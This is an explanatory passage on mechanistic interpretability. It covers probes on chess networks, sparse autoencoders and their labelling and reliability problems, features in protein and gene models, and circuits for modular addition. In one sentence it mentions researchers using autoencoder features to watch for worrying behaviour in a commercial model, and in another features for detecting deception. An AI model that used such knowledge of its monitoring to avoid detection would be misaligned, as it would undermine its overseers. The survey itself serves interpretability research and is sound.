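Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are no use. Experts labelled 240 positions for them. Probes that had learned from ordinary chess became less accurate, falling from 84% to 72% for knight outposts with the best method. The paper describes the drops as 10–20%, although those in its main table range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. It attributes them to the network relying on memorised patterns. But the probes had also learned only from ordinary positions,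 so the network could still represent a concept that its probe no longer recognised. (Changed conditions are a problem for other interpretations too, not just for probes.)

The network's play is separate evidence. Lomasov and colleagues say its performance collapses on Chess960, but Ruoss and colleagues measured this on a much smaller version with 9 million parameters, whose rating fell from 2054 to 1539. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a new network of the larger size to copy Stockfish's best moves. It made legal moves 90% of the time even on boards with as many as 15 white knights, although most of its moves there were poor.

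In a tournament against five weak versions of Stockfish, the new network placed third in ordinary chess but fifth in Chess960. Its rating on the chess site Lichess was nearly the same for both, at 1550 for ordinary chess and 1571 for Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that this is because human opponents also depend on memorised openings. The network's knowledge of the rules seems to carry over to strange positions, but only some of its strategy does.

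### What a failed probe leaves open

When a probe fails, the network may not represent the concept at all, or it may represent it in a form the probe can't read. McGrath and colleagues imagine a network with one neuron for each square, which activates when a player can capture the opponent's queen on that square. A probe limited to a few neurons would detect the capture only on the most likely squares. This might be why concepts about pawns, which can be spread all over the board, were often hard to read from AlphaZero.

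The network may also have the parts of a concept but combine them differently. Stockfish's score for threats was fairly hard to read from AlphaZero, although probes could easily read specific threats, such as whether a player could capture the queen. AlphaZero may weigh the threats differently than Stockfish does.

A low probe score may also mean that the network has replaced the concept with a better one. Late in training, Stockfish's score for material became harder to read from AlphaZero's later layers, while the simple difference in the number of pieces became easier to read in deeper layers. That would make sense if AlphaZero had developed its own way of valuing pieces. To see this possibility, the researchers had to compare the low probe score with the result for a related concept, and they knew which one to try because they understood chess.

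Even a successful probe can look only for concepts that people can already recognise, because someone has to label the examples or write a program that does. If AlphaZero had an idea that no chess player had ever thought of, nobody could have labelled the positions that contained it. To extract new concepts from AlphaZero, Schut and colleagues had to develop a method that didn't start from human labels.

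## Labelling the features that sparse autoencoders find

Sparse autoencoders find features in a network's activations without researchers having to name any concepts first. Researchers then try to work out what the features mean. In principle, a feature could represent an idea that no chess player or biologist has ever had. But whoever labels it has to use concepts people already have, which reintroduces the human context that the method initially leaves out.

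### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is itself a small neural network. Given an activation x, it assigns a weight to each of its features, and most of the weights are zero. It then multiplies each feature's direction by its weight and adds the results to a fixed list of numbers, the bias b:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here d₁ is the direction of feature 1 and f₁ is its weight, which can't be negative. A feature is active when its weight is above zero. There are usually many more features than neurons, to allow for superposition.

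Training adjusts the directions, the bias and the rule for choosing weights so as to keep a number called the loss as low as possible over millions of activations. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give its general form. A simple version is:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The rebuilt activation is x̂, and the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of x and x̂. The number λ sets the size of the penalty for using features. Many newer autoencoders have no such penalty and instead keep only the largest weights, often 32 of them, and set the rest to zero.

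The layer with two neurons and three colours that illustrated superposition makes a convenient example. Red was the direction (1, 0), green was (−0.5, 0.87), and the two together gave the activation (0.5, 0.87). Suppose the bias is zero and λ is 0.1. There are several ways to rebuild that activation with weights of 1:

| Active features | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Price | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
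| Red | (1, 0) | 1.01 | 0.1 | 1.11 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Yellow, an extra feature with direction (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Red and green light make yellow. Reconstructing yellow from a red feature alone leaves a large error, and adding a green feature removes it. But a sparse autoencoder with room for a separate yellow feature can get the same result with one active feature instead of two. Since training penalizes active features, training favors learning a yellow feature even if the network only combines red with green.

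The training loss doesn't refer to human concepts, though the features a sparse autoencoder finds do depend on the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, reconstructing activations can't separate them without further assumptions. Quine's linguist similarly couldn't tell whether a word referred to rabbits or to attached rabbit parts.

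Anthropic used the method on a one-layer transformer in 2023 and on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, in 2024. The company still relies on it for safety work. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that when a model behaves worryingly in a conversation, researchers typically look for important features that were active then, and may watch for those features in other conversations.

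### Writing and scoring the labels

To label a feature, researchers run the network on many inputs and collect the ones that activate the feature most strongly. A person, or more often a language model, then describes what these inputs have in common.

Researchers then score the description by how well it predicts the feature on new inputs. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual methods. In simulation, a language model reads the description and estimates how active the feature will be on each token, and researchers compare the estimates with the real values. This takes a lot of compute, so many studies use detection, in which the language model only picks out the passages that activate the feature. In a variant called fuzzing, researchers mark certain tokens in the passages, and the language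 model judges whether the right tokens are marked.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used detection to score descriptions of about 32,000 features from Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They tested each description on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that didn't, so guessing would be right about half the time. The average score was 0.72. A quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8. A description about adverbs of frequency, such as "often", scored 0.99, and one that just read "Punctuation marks" scored 0.49.

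So for perhaps a quarter of these features, the description was little better than no description. The language model may have missed something simple, or the feature may not follow any concept at all, so this fraction doesn't measure how many of the features are alien concepts. A high score can also mislead. If a network had a category that people lack, the language model would probably choose the nearest human one, and that label would score well if it covered most of the cases. The learned letter concepts that only roughly matched "starts with b" were a mild example of this.

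### One neuron, several meanings

The description also depends on which inputs the describer sees. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this before sparse autoencoders became popular, when they studied single neurons in Google's language model BERT for *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer. Among questions from Quora, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases.

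Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have confidently chosen a clear label. The team repeated the exercise with 25 neurons and four collections, and found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. They also tested random directions. Two people looking at the top ten sentences both saw a pattern for 80% of the neurons and 82% of the random directions, but for only 14% of sentence groups drawn at random.

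Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the ten that lie furthest along any direction are likely to resemble each other. Each collection also occupies its own region of the activation space, so a different group of similar sentences lies furthest along the direction in each. Some directions had a steadier meaning. For 27% of the pairs of words and neurons the team checked in the novels, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 7.4% of pairs showed a steady trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

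Sparse autoencoder features should be cleaner than neurons, but they can have a similar problem. Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA from all kinds of living things. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* lists prophages, which are virus DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome, among the things the model learned to represent. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested the feature labelled "prophage" on many genomes. The feature was active in just the right places in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active mostly elsewhere. As a detector it scored 0.636, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The label is therefore useful, but more accurate for some genomes than others.

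### Different features from the same network

An autoencoder's training starts from random numbers, and a different start gives a partly different set of features. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, with the same data in the same order. They paired the features of one with those of the other to maximize overall similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its similarity to its partner was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. Only 42% of features were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, 30% were shared.

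Adding more runs matched more features, but only slowly. After nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical run had still not appeared in any other. Some of these unmatched features had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87, but its closest available match in another run had a similarity of only 0.10.

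These percentages depend on the setup, since larger autoencoders agreed less with each other and longer training made them agree more. Earlier studies, with smaller autoencoders and an older design, found over 90% of features in common. Still, two autoencoders can rebuild the same activations about equally well from different features, much as Quine's rival translation manuals could fit the same conversations. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up the activation space but shouldn't be taken as a list of what the network truly uses.

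This makes alien concepts harder both to confirm and to rule out. An unfamiliar feature that appears in only one run may be an accident, but discarding every such feature would have meant losing the Supreme Court one. A concept missing from one run may well appear in the next.

### Features that come apart

Leask and colleagues asked whether features are basic units. They took an autoencoder with 49,152 features from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and trained a second autoencoder to rebuild each feature's direction from a set of 2,304 simpler directions, using about four at a time. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The parts of a rugby feature included words beginning with R and references to Ireland.

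The penalty on active features encourages such combinations, just as it did in the yellow example. The Einstein combination is easy to interpret because people recognise it. But a feature that looks alien might also be a combination of familiar things, grouped because they often occur together in the data. The decomposition was only partial, as the simpler directions accounted for about 55% of the variation in the original ones.

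Making the autoencoder smaller doesn't solve the problem, because a small one misses features. An autoencoder with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure". One with 768 features had no similar feature, and its errors rose more sharply on inputs where the "make sure" feature was active. Of the 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in the smaller autoencoder. Leask and colleagues therefore doubt that any size gives a complete list of basic features, and suggest choosing the size that suits the task.

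Researchers also choose how much text a feature should describe. Autoencoders normally work on one token at a time, and Der and colleagues find many of the resulting features "boring" because they follow grammar or particular words. The researchers tried averaging the activations over a whole message before training the autoencoder. In one example, a chatbot wrongly answered that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The strongest single-token features were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest whole-message feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

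A language model acting as judge preferred the averaged features to the ordinary ones 77% of the time as a complete description of a message. But it could pick the message out of a group of ten only 74% of the time using the averaged features, against 95% using the ordinary ones, which often revealed specific words. Both sets summarise the same activations and neither is the correct one, though someone worried about deception would probably want the averaged features.

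### Good labels for a network that has learned nothing

Heap and colleagues tested the labelling process on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the parameters with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the activations of the resulting networks. In many settings, the labels for the features these autoencoders found scored about as well as those for the trained networks, though the gap was wider for the smallest models. As a control, they gave each word a new set of random numbers every time it appeared, and the scores dropped to roughly chance.

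The labels for the random networks were correct. Even a random network treats the same word in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for a single word, and a description such as "the word *Tuesday*" is easy to write and confirm. In later layers, the trained networks' features responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts, while the random networks' features stayed close to individual words.

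A high average score therefore shows that the features track something in the input, but that structure may have been present before the network processed it. Comparing each result with one from a random network is an easy precaution, and in other fields the difference can be clearer. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

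### What the features leave out

Even perfect labels would cover only the part of the activation that the autoencoder reconstructs. Using 128 times as many features (98,304 instead of 768) reduced the average error for GPT-2 from 2.72 to 1.14, a little under 60%. When Leask and colleagues replaced the real activation with the larger autoencoder's approximation, GPT-2 kept 98% of its performance, on a scale where deleting the activation scores 0.

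The part of the activations that autoencoders miss can also grow where the network is hardest to understand. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studied Geneformer, a model trained on the activity of genes in individual cells. The autoencoders accounted for 85% of the variation in activations at the layers where they did best, but only 77% at the last layer.

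Some of the remainder may be noise, but some concepts may not fit the method's assumption that each is a single direction. GPT-2's features for the days of the week, for instance, together form a circle. *Weird features in protein LLMs*, a forum post, argues that biological models contain unusual features that sparse autoencoders might not reliably capture. If a network represented a concept in an unfamiliar way, that concept could well end up in the remainder, with no feature for anyone to label.

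### Features in a protein model

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model treats the chain as text, with each amino acid as a token. ESM-2, one of the best known, learned by predicting amino acids that were hidden from it. Protein sequences are products of evolution, so any concepts the model shares with biologists didn't come from human writing. Biologists have also spent decades recording what the parts of proteins do. *Sparse autoencoders for single cell models* argues that researchers can check their findings against this knowledge, which they often can't do with ordinary language models.

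In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied a small version of ESM-2 with six layers of 320 neurons. They trained autoencoders with 10,240 features for each layer and compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a reviewed database of proteins. The concepts included binding sites, where a protein attaches to another molecule, and motifs, which are recurring patterns. A feature matched a concept if it scored above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. A perfect score of 1 meant that the feature was active in every region with the concept and nowhere else.

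The scoring was lenient in one way. One feature was active at only two positions in a region hundreds of amino acids long, in a family of enzymes called tyrosine recombinases. That is about 1% of the region's amino acids, but Simon and Zou scored the feature by the share of regions in which it was active, which was 100%. This is a fair way to credit a precise feature, but the label "tyrosine recombinase" then describes where the feature occurs better than what it responds to.

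At the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. When Simon and Zou shuffled the network's parameters and repeated the analysis, no features matched the biological concepts, although hundreds still matched single amino acids, the protein equivalent of single words. This control separated the trained network from the shuffled one much more clearly than it did for Heap and colleagues, probably because a binding site is harder to read directly from the input than a word is. So ESM-2 seems to have learned some of the same concepts as biologists, which supports the idea that the world itself makes certain concepts useful.

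Across the layers, fewer than 20% of features matched a Swiss-Prot concept. Simon and Zou therefore gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet examples of proteins that activated a feature to different degrees, along with the database's notes on those proteins, and asked it to describe the feature. Claude then used the description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. For 1,200 features, the typical correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72. Features that matched a Swiss-Prot concept were hardly any easier to describe than the rest.

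That suggests many of the unmatched features aren't very alien. One of them was active on a shape called a hexapeptide beta helix, which biologists had already named but Swiss-Prot didn't label. Databases have many such gaps because identifying a motif in the laboratory takes a lot of work. One specialist database had only about 350 motifs by 2025, according to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*. But Simon and Zou left out features that too few proteins activated strongly, and the strangest features may be among those. Claude's descriptions also drew on what people had already written about the proteins.

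Some features remain unmatched even with larger collections of labels. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model that predicts how proteins fold, and compares its features with more than 9,000 concepts. Only 13.7% of the features received a label, compared with 1.1% for an autoencoder with untrained directions. Most of the labelled features were active on a few amino acids in each member of a protein family. The trained autoencoder also left 9% of the variation unexplained.

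By contrast, *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agents wrote detailed descriptions of all 16,384 features from a newer protein model. The agents assigned 3,096 features to structural motifs, for example, and 2,984 to binding sites. The two protein models differ, but the labelling procedure probably explains more of the contrast, because a language model will nearly always produce a description when asked, even for a feature that matches nothing in a database.

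### Telling a discovery from an artefact

When a feature matches no known concept, researchers can check whether it also appears in a random version of the network, whether it reappears in new training runs, and whether it behaves the same way on data from another source. They can also remove it and see what changes. Kendiukhov did this with 50 well-labelled features in Geneformer. Typically, removing a feature disturbed the model's predictions for the genes in the feature's label 2.4 times as much as those for other genes.

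A feature without a label comes with no such prediction, so researchers look for other clues. Kendiukhov found database matches for 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of those in a similar model, scGPT. When he grouped Geneformer's features by which ones tend to be active together, nearly all, matched or not, fell into groups with themes such as cell division or metabolism. An unmatched feature's group might hint at what the feature is for, but this is weak evidence because this kind of method assigns a group to almost any feature that has connections to others.

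Outside evidence is better, when it exists. One of Simon and Zou's features was active at a particular position in a pattern called the Nudix motif. It was also strongly active in one protein that Swiss-Prot didn't list as having the motif. Another database, InterPro, did list it, so the activation no longer looked like a mistake. They suggest that another feature marks unrecorded binding sites in certain bacterial enzymes, but say this still needs to be validated.

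Other researchers also treat unexplained features as leads. Adams and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, suggest that features that help predict a protein's properties but have no known function may be involved in unknown mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* looked for features linked to heat resistance in nanobodies (small antibody fragments). Some of these features picked out chemical bonds already known to stabilise nanobodies, while others picked out specific amino acids that nobody had studied in this role, which laboratories can now test.

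Kendiukhov compared features on a large scale with the results of experiments in which biologists had turned down individual genes and recorded how the cells responded. For 48 transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off, he tested whether the features responded specifically to each one's known targets. They did for only 3 of the 48, or 5 when he trained the autoencoders on cells from more tissues. The features had good biological labels, but those labels mostly reflected which genes tend to be active together. Someone who used them to infer which gene controls which would usually have been wrong.

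The interpretability company Goodfire reports a more successful case in its *Life Sciences* pages. Researchers looked inside a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from blood samples and found that it relied mostly on patterns in the lengths of DNA fragments. They built a simple classifier based on these patterns, and it also worked on a separate group of people. Goodfire attributes the finding to reverse-engineering the model and doesn't mention a sparse autoencoder feature.

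People already knew how to measure fragment length, just as they already had a name for the Nudix motif. In both cases, the model led them to a new fact that they could state in existing terms. If a concept needed new terms, researchers might have a feature that kept predicting experimental results correctly, while no label they tried adequately described it. They would then have to study how the network computes and uses the feature.

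## Recovering an algorithm without already knowing its central idea

Someone who can watch every step of a computation may still miss the idea behind it. In a 2024 dialogue, Benson-Tilsen imagines finding a working computer in the ruins of an alien civilisation. An investigator can see its memory changing in complex patterns and wants to know what algorithm, or step-by-step method, it is running. People could understand the algorithm, but it relies on an idea no human has had.

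### Why memory is a scrambled view of an idea

Benson-Tilsen makes the problem more concrete by giving an ordinary computer to someone called Green, who has never heard of a hash table. A program uses a hash table to store items so that it can find them quickly. It does a fixed calculation on each item's name to get the number of the slot where the item goes.

Suppose a table has seven slots, numbered 0 to 6. The calculation adds up the alphabet positions of a word's letters and takes the remainder after dividing by 7. "Dog" gives 4 + 15 + 7 = 26, which leaves 5, so the entry for dogs goes in slot 5. To find it later, the program repeats the calculation and goes straight to that slot. "Bee" gives 12, which also leaves 5. Slot 5 is taken, so the program might put the entry for bees in slot 6.

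Green sees only the slots filling up. If the program had stored bees first, bees would be in slot 5 and dogs in slot 6. In a table with eleven slots, dogs would go in slot 4 and bees in slot 1. Real hash tables scatter items much more thoroughly. In some programming languages, such as Python, the calculation can change each time a program starts, and the table may also occupy a different part of the memory. Nothing is missing from the memory, but most of what Green sees there has little to do with the algorithm's central idea.

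An expert might recognise a hash table from signs such as two items being assigned to the same slot, or the program moving everything to a larger table. Benson-Tilsen accepts this, but Green doesn't know what to look for. By contrast, when Michael Faraday studied electricity and magnetism, he could move magnets and wires and observe the forces fairly directly.

### Working on the same problem

Green could look for correlations in the memory, or simulate various algorithms and compare the results. Benson-Tilsen describes these as ways of getting the idea from the data. An investigator who works this way keeps a new idea only if it soon improves predictions about the memory. Benson-Tilsen thinks this makes the right idea harder to reach, because that idea may need a lot of development before it predicts anything. Green could also try ideas that people already have, but nobody has the right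 one for the alien computer.

Benson-Tilsen then offers the hint that people in the year 3000 will call the alien algorithm "J-trees". By then they will have invented J-trees themselves, without having decoded the alien computer, because J-trees are useful to anyone who does enough with computers. An investigator could therefore speed up the discovery by setting the alien machine aside for a while and trying to make a human computer do something difficult.

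The same advice would work for Green. If Green had to run a slow calculation on every item in a long list with many repeats, Green would want a quick way to check whether an item had already come up, and might well invent a hash table. That task is a strong hint, but even a vague instruction to program a computer for a large business would lead Green toward the idea. Similarly, someone who has learned addition can understand much of what happens inside a calculator without opening it, because their mind now contains a twin of its central idea, as gemini modeling requires.

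Benson-Tilsen concludes that people who want to understand minds should mainly study thinking itself, by observing their own thinking, deliberately changing it and looking for principles that explain the results. He expects that studying the brain's electrical activity would also work in the very long run, but mostly as a side effect, just as someone who studied football in enough detail would eventually need quantum mechanics. He intends the story to apply to interpretability too.

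This advice can fail if Green runs an automatic search for a program that does the job, because the program it finds might contain a hash table that Green never notices. Training a neural network is a search of this kind, so people can build a very capable AI system without learning the ideas it uses. Benson-Tilsen would say that Green understands hash tables only if Green can do things like build one from scratch, adapt the idea to another purpose, or explain it to someone else.

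### Physics as an alien machine

Dmitry Vaintrob, who writes about physics and neural networks, agrees with about half of this. He replies that people have already decoded a very alien machine, the physical world. It turned out to be nothing like what people expected, since even waves, particles, space and time aren't quite what they seem. Physicists worked this out through deep thinking and experiment, and Vaintrob thinks experiment contributed more.

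Vaintrob's main example is quantum mechanics. In 1900 Max Planck proposed that energy comes in fixed amounts. For the next 25 years, physicists patched together rules about which orbits an electron could have. They admitted the rules didn't make sense, but the rules roughly matched the measurements. Werner Heisenberg then found that a table of numbers from this makeshift theory worked much better as a matrix, a grid of numbers with its own rule for multiplication. That explained many of the separate results at once, though physicists took longer still to develop the modern concepts. Vaintrob admits this history is slightly cartoonish, but it supports his point that a rough idea can be a step towards the right one. He adds that physicists have often reached the same theory by different routes.

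Commenters objected that physics is unusually easy in some respects. Physicists can collect almost unlimited data and can often test a theory decisively, so they can recover from a poor starting idea. Physics is also unusually compositional, meaning that someone who understands the parts can usually work out the whole. By contrast, scientists understand single neurons much better than large groups of them. In economics, it may be easy to predict what one player will do in a game but very hard to predict what two will do together.

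One answer was that researchers can test their ideas even more easily on neural networks. This addresses the objection about testing but not the one about composition, because superposition and the dependence of elements on context both suggest that a network's parts may not combine in a simple way.

A comment on the original dialogue suggests a compromise, in which researchers who look for patterns in a network may be laying the groundwork for someone else's idea. Naturalists before Charles Darwin had the wrong explanations, but they had organised their observations using concepts such as "species" and "life cycle". Darwin would have had a much harder time starting from raw descriptions of birds.

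### Circuits

To recover a network's algorithm, researchers usually look for a circuit, a set of connected elements that together carry out one identifiable computation. Neel Nanda's forum post *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* describes one that continues repeated text. Suppose a language model reads the surname Dursley as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reads another "D". One attention head has already marked each token with the one before it. A second head finds the token marked with "D", which is "urs", and predicts that "urs" will come next. Nanda said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that he and his colleagues at Anthropic had found this circuit in every model they examined, up to 13 billion parameters.

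He also described his general strategy, which is to start from the parts of a network that already have a meaning, such as the input tokens and the final predictions, and use them to work out what happens in between. This is easier when the network uses a familiar idea, like looking up what came next last time. Networks that do arithmetic are a better test of the dispute between Benson-Tilsen and Vaintrob, because some use methods that surprised researchers.

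### Addition on a circle

A meeting that starts at 10 o'clock and lasts three hours ends at 1 o'clock. This is addition modulo 12, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly memorised those pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it became almost perfect on pairs it had never seen. Researchers call this sudden change grokking.

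The network must have learned a general method by then. It used rotations, whereas most people would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more.

To see how this works, let p be the modulus and imagine the numbers from 0 to p − 1 spaced evenly around a circle. The number a corresponds to a rotation by the angle 2πka/p, where k is a whole number that sets the size of each step. Doing one rotation after another adds the numbers, and going past a full turn takes care of the remainder. For a = 5, b = 4 and p = 7, the right answer is 2, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2. With k = 1, each step is 51.4 degrees, and the method goes as follows:

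1. Look up the cosine and sine of each number's angle. For 5 they are −0.22 and −0.97, and for 4 they are −0.90 and −0.43.
2. Combine them to get the cosine and sine of the total angle. The cosine is (−0.22 × −0.90) − (−0.97 × −0.43), or about −0.22. The sine comes from a similar formula and is about 0.97. These belong to an angle of 102.9 degrees, which is two steps around the circle.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), and choose the answer with the highest score.

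For c = 2, a + b − c is 7, which is exactly one full turn. The cosine of a full turn is 1, the highest value a cosine can have. Any other answer from 0 to 6 leaves the rotation somewhere short of or past a full turn, so it scores less. The same is true for other values of k:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
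| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With only k = 1, the answers 1 and 3 score fairly close to the right answer. The problem is much worse modulo 113, where the runner-up scores 0.998. Adding the scores for several values of k helps because the right answer scores highest for every k, while the wrong answers that come close vary with k. Nanda's network used five values, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. He told AXRP that the choice is basically arbitrary.

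The first step is easy for a network, which only has to memorise a cosine and a sine for each of 113 numbers. The last step is also easy, since it only multiplies the results of step 2 by fixed numbers and adds them. Step 2 is hard because the network has to multiply a value from one input by a value from the other, which it does with its attention heads and neurons.

Nanda and colleagues had good evidence for this account. When they replaced the network's output scores with the cosine formula, its error on new pairs fell by about 80%, so what the formula left out was mostly noise. Removing any one of the five values of k made the network much worse, while removing all values outside those five improved it. The formula predicts that the last step uses only ten directions in the neurons' activations, a cosine and a sine for each k. Removing them made the network do worse than random guessing.

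Understanding the circuit also let the researchers see progress that the network's test results didn't show. Throughout training, they measured how well the network would do if it could use only the five values of k. This score began to improve long before the network got better at new pairs. The circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, and the sudden improvement on new pairs came afterwards, as the network got rid of what it had memorised.

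### Recognising an idea or discovering one

Nanda describes the algorithm as unexpected. The first clue came when his colleague Tom Lieberum noticed that the network's activations rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers changed. That made Fourier analysis, which breaks a repeating pattern into simple waves, the natural tool. The analysis showed that a handful of waves accounted for almost everything.

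This supports Vaintrob's view that careful measurement can reveal a method nobody had predicted. But the researchers already knew Fourier analysis, which is about two centuries old, so they were more like the expert who recognises a hash table than like Green. Without that knowledge, they would still have seen the waves, but it is hard to say how much of the method they would have worked out.

Networks that learned to multiply are a more revealing case, because researchers first analyzed them with the wrong kind of wave. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) explains that they used the same Fourier analysis, which suits addition, and found all the possible waves instead of a few. This suggested that the networks multiplied using a different and less interpretable algorithm. Multiplication has its own version of the Fourier transform, and with that version a few waves were again enough.

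The network turns multiplication into addition by using exponents, much as people once did with tables of logarithms. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which covers every number except 0. Since 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, adding the exponents gives their product as 3⁹. The powers repeat every six steps, so 3⁹ equals 3³, which is 6. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, because 20 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7.

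For a time, a network using a fairly simple method looked much harder to understand than it was. Mathematicians have long used these exponents, so researchers didn't have to invent the missing idea, but they did have to think of trying it. When a network looks uninterpretable, people who have tried only one set of terms can't tell whether it contains an alien concept or they are describing it in the wrong terms.

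Nanda warns that people overrate the result for addition. He had picked an unusually easy problem, a small network with one clean task, and he expects real models to be much more complicated. Some evidence suggests that larger models also have compact circuits for addition. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model from Meta, uses the same 28 neurons in one layer to add plain numbers, find the month six months after August and find the day five days after Wednesday.

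### The clock and the pizza

Even for modular addition, researchers have disagreed about what networks do. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar networks to add modulo 59. One was a standard transformer, and the other had fixed attention, so it couldn't easily use attention to multiply. They concluded that the standard transformer used the method above, which they called the clock, while the other used a new method, the pizza.

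Both methods begin by placing the numbers on a circle. The pizza method then finds the point halfway between the two inputs, which lies inside the circle. On a clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 is in the direction of 2, and so is the point halfway between 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 on a clock. So do 6 and 10, whose halfway point is in the direction of 8, directly opposite 2. All the pairs with the same total have halfway points on a single line through the centre, and different totals have different lines, like cuts through a pizza. The network only has to identify the line, not which side of the centre the point is on. It can remove the difference between the sides by taking an absolute value, which is easy for neurons, so it doesn't need to multiply the inputs.

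This method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The point halfway between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the point halfway between 2 and 8, although one pair adds up to 8 and the other to 10. No two numbers are exactly opposite modulo 59, but some are nearly so. The formula for the scores reflects this weakness:

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The second part is the clock's formula. The first part is smaller when the inputs are further apart on the circle. For 5 and 4 modulo 7 it is 0.90, so the scores hardly change. For 5 and 1 it is 0.22, so the right answer's score exceeds the others by much less. Combining several circles helps because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. The network with fixed attention was 32.8% accurate when Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles and 91.4% accurate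 when they kept three.

Zhong and colleagues had strong evidence that the pizza formula fitted this network better. When they isolated one circle at a time, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the output scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. In the standard transformer, the score for the right answer depended much less on how far apart the inputs were than it did in this network.

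Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the two original networks and reached a different conclusion. They grouped the neurons that used the same value of k and studied each group as a whole. If a network had already added the angles by that stage, as the clock method requires, the group's activations should form a ring. If it had only added the two points, the activations should form a filled disc. Both networks produced a disc. They also proved that neurons of the observed type can't produce the ring if they treat the two inputs alike. They say that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice".

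If they are right, even the best-known result in this area needs correcting, though only in its account of the intermediate steps. The network still places numbers on circles and gives the highest score to the right answer, and the clock and pizza formulas differ only by the factor that depends on a − b. Zhong and colleagues measured real differences between their two networks, so part of the disagreement is about how different two computations must be to count as separate algorithms. As with Quine's rival translation manuals, both descriptions lead to the same answers, but here researchers could examine the intermediate steps and find evidence for one of them.

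### Rival readings of group networks

The rotations of a circle form a group, which in mathematics is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 ways to rearrange five cards form another. Doing one rearrangement and then another always has the same effect as a single rearrangement, and a network can learn to predict which one. This task is harder than modular addition, partly because the order of the rearrangements matters.

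*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that the Fourier method is specific to modular addition, and proposes a more general version based on representation theory, which represents each operation in a group as a matrix. Multiplying two matrices then corresponds to doing one operation after the other. For example, a rotation becomes a small matrix of cosines and sines. Under this proposal, a network trained to combine rearrangements looks up a matrix for each of the two inputs, multiplies them, and gives the highest score to the rearrangement whose matrix matches the result.

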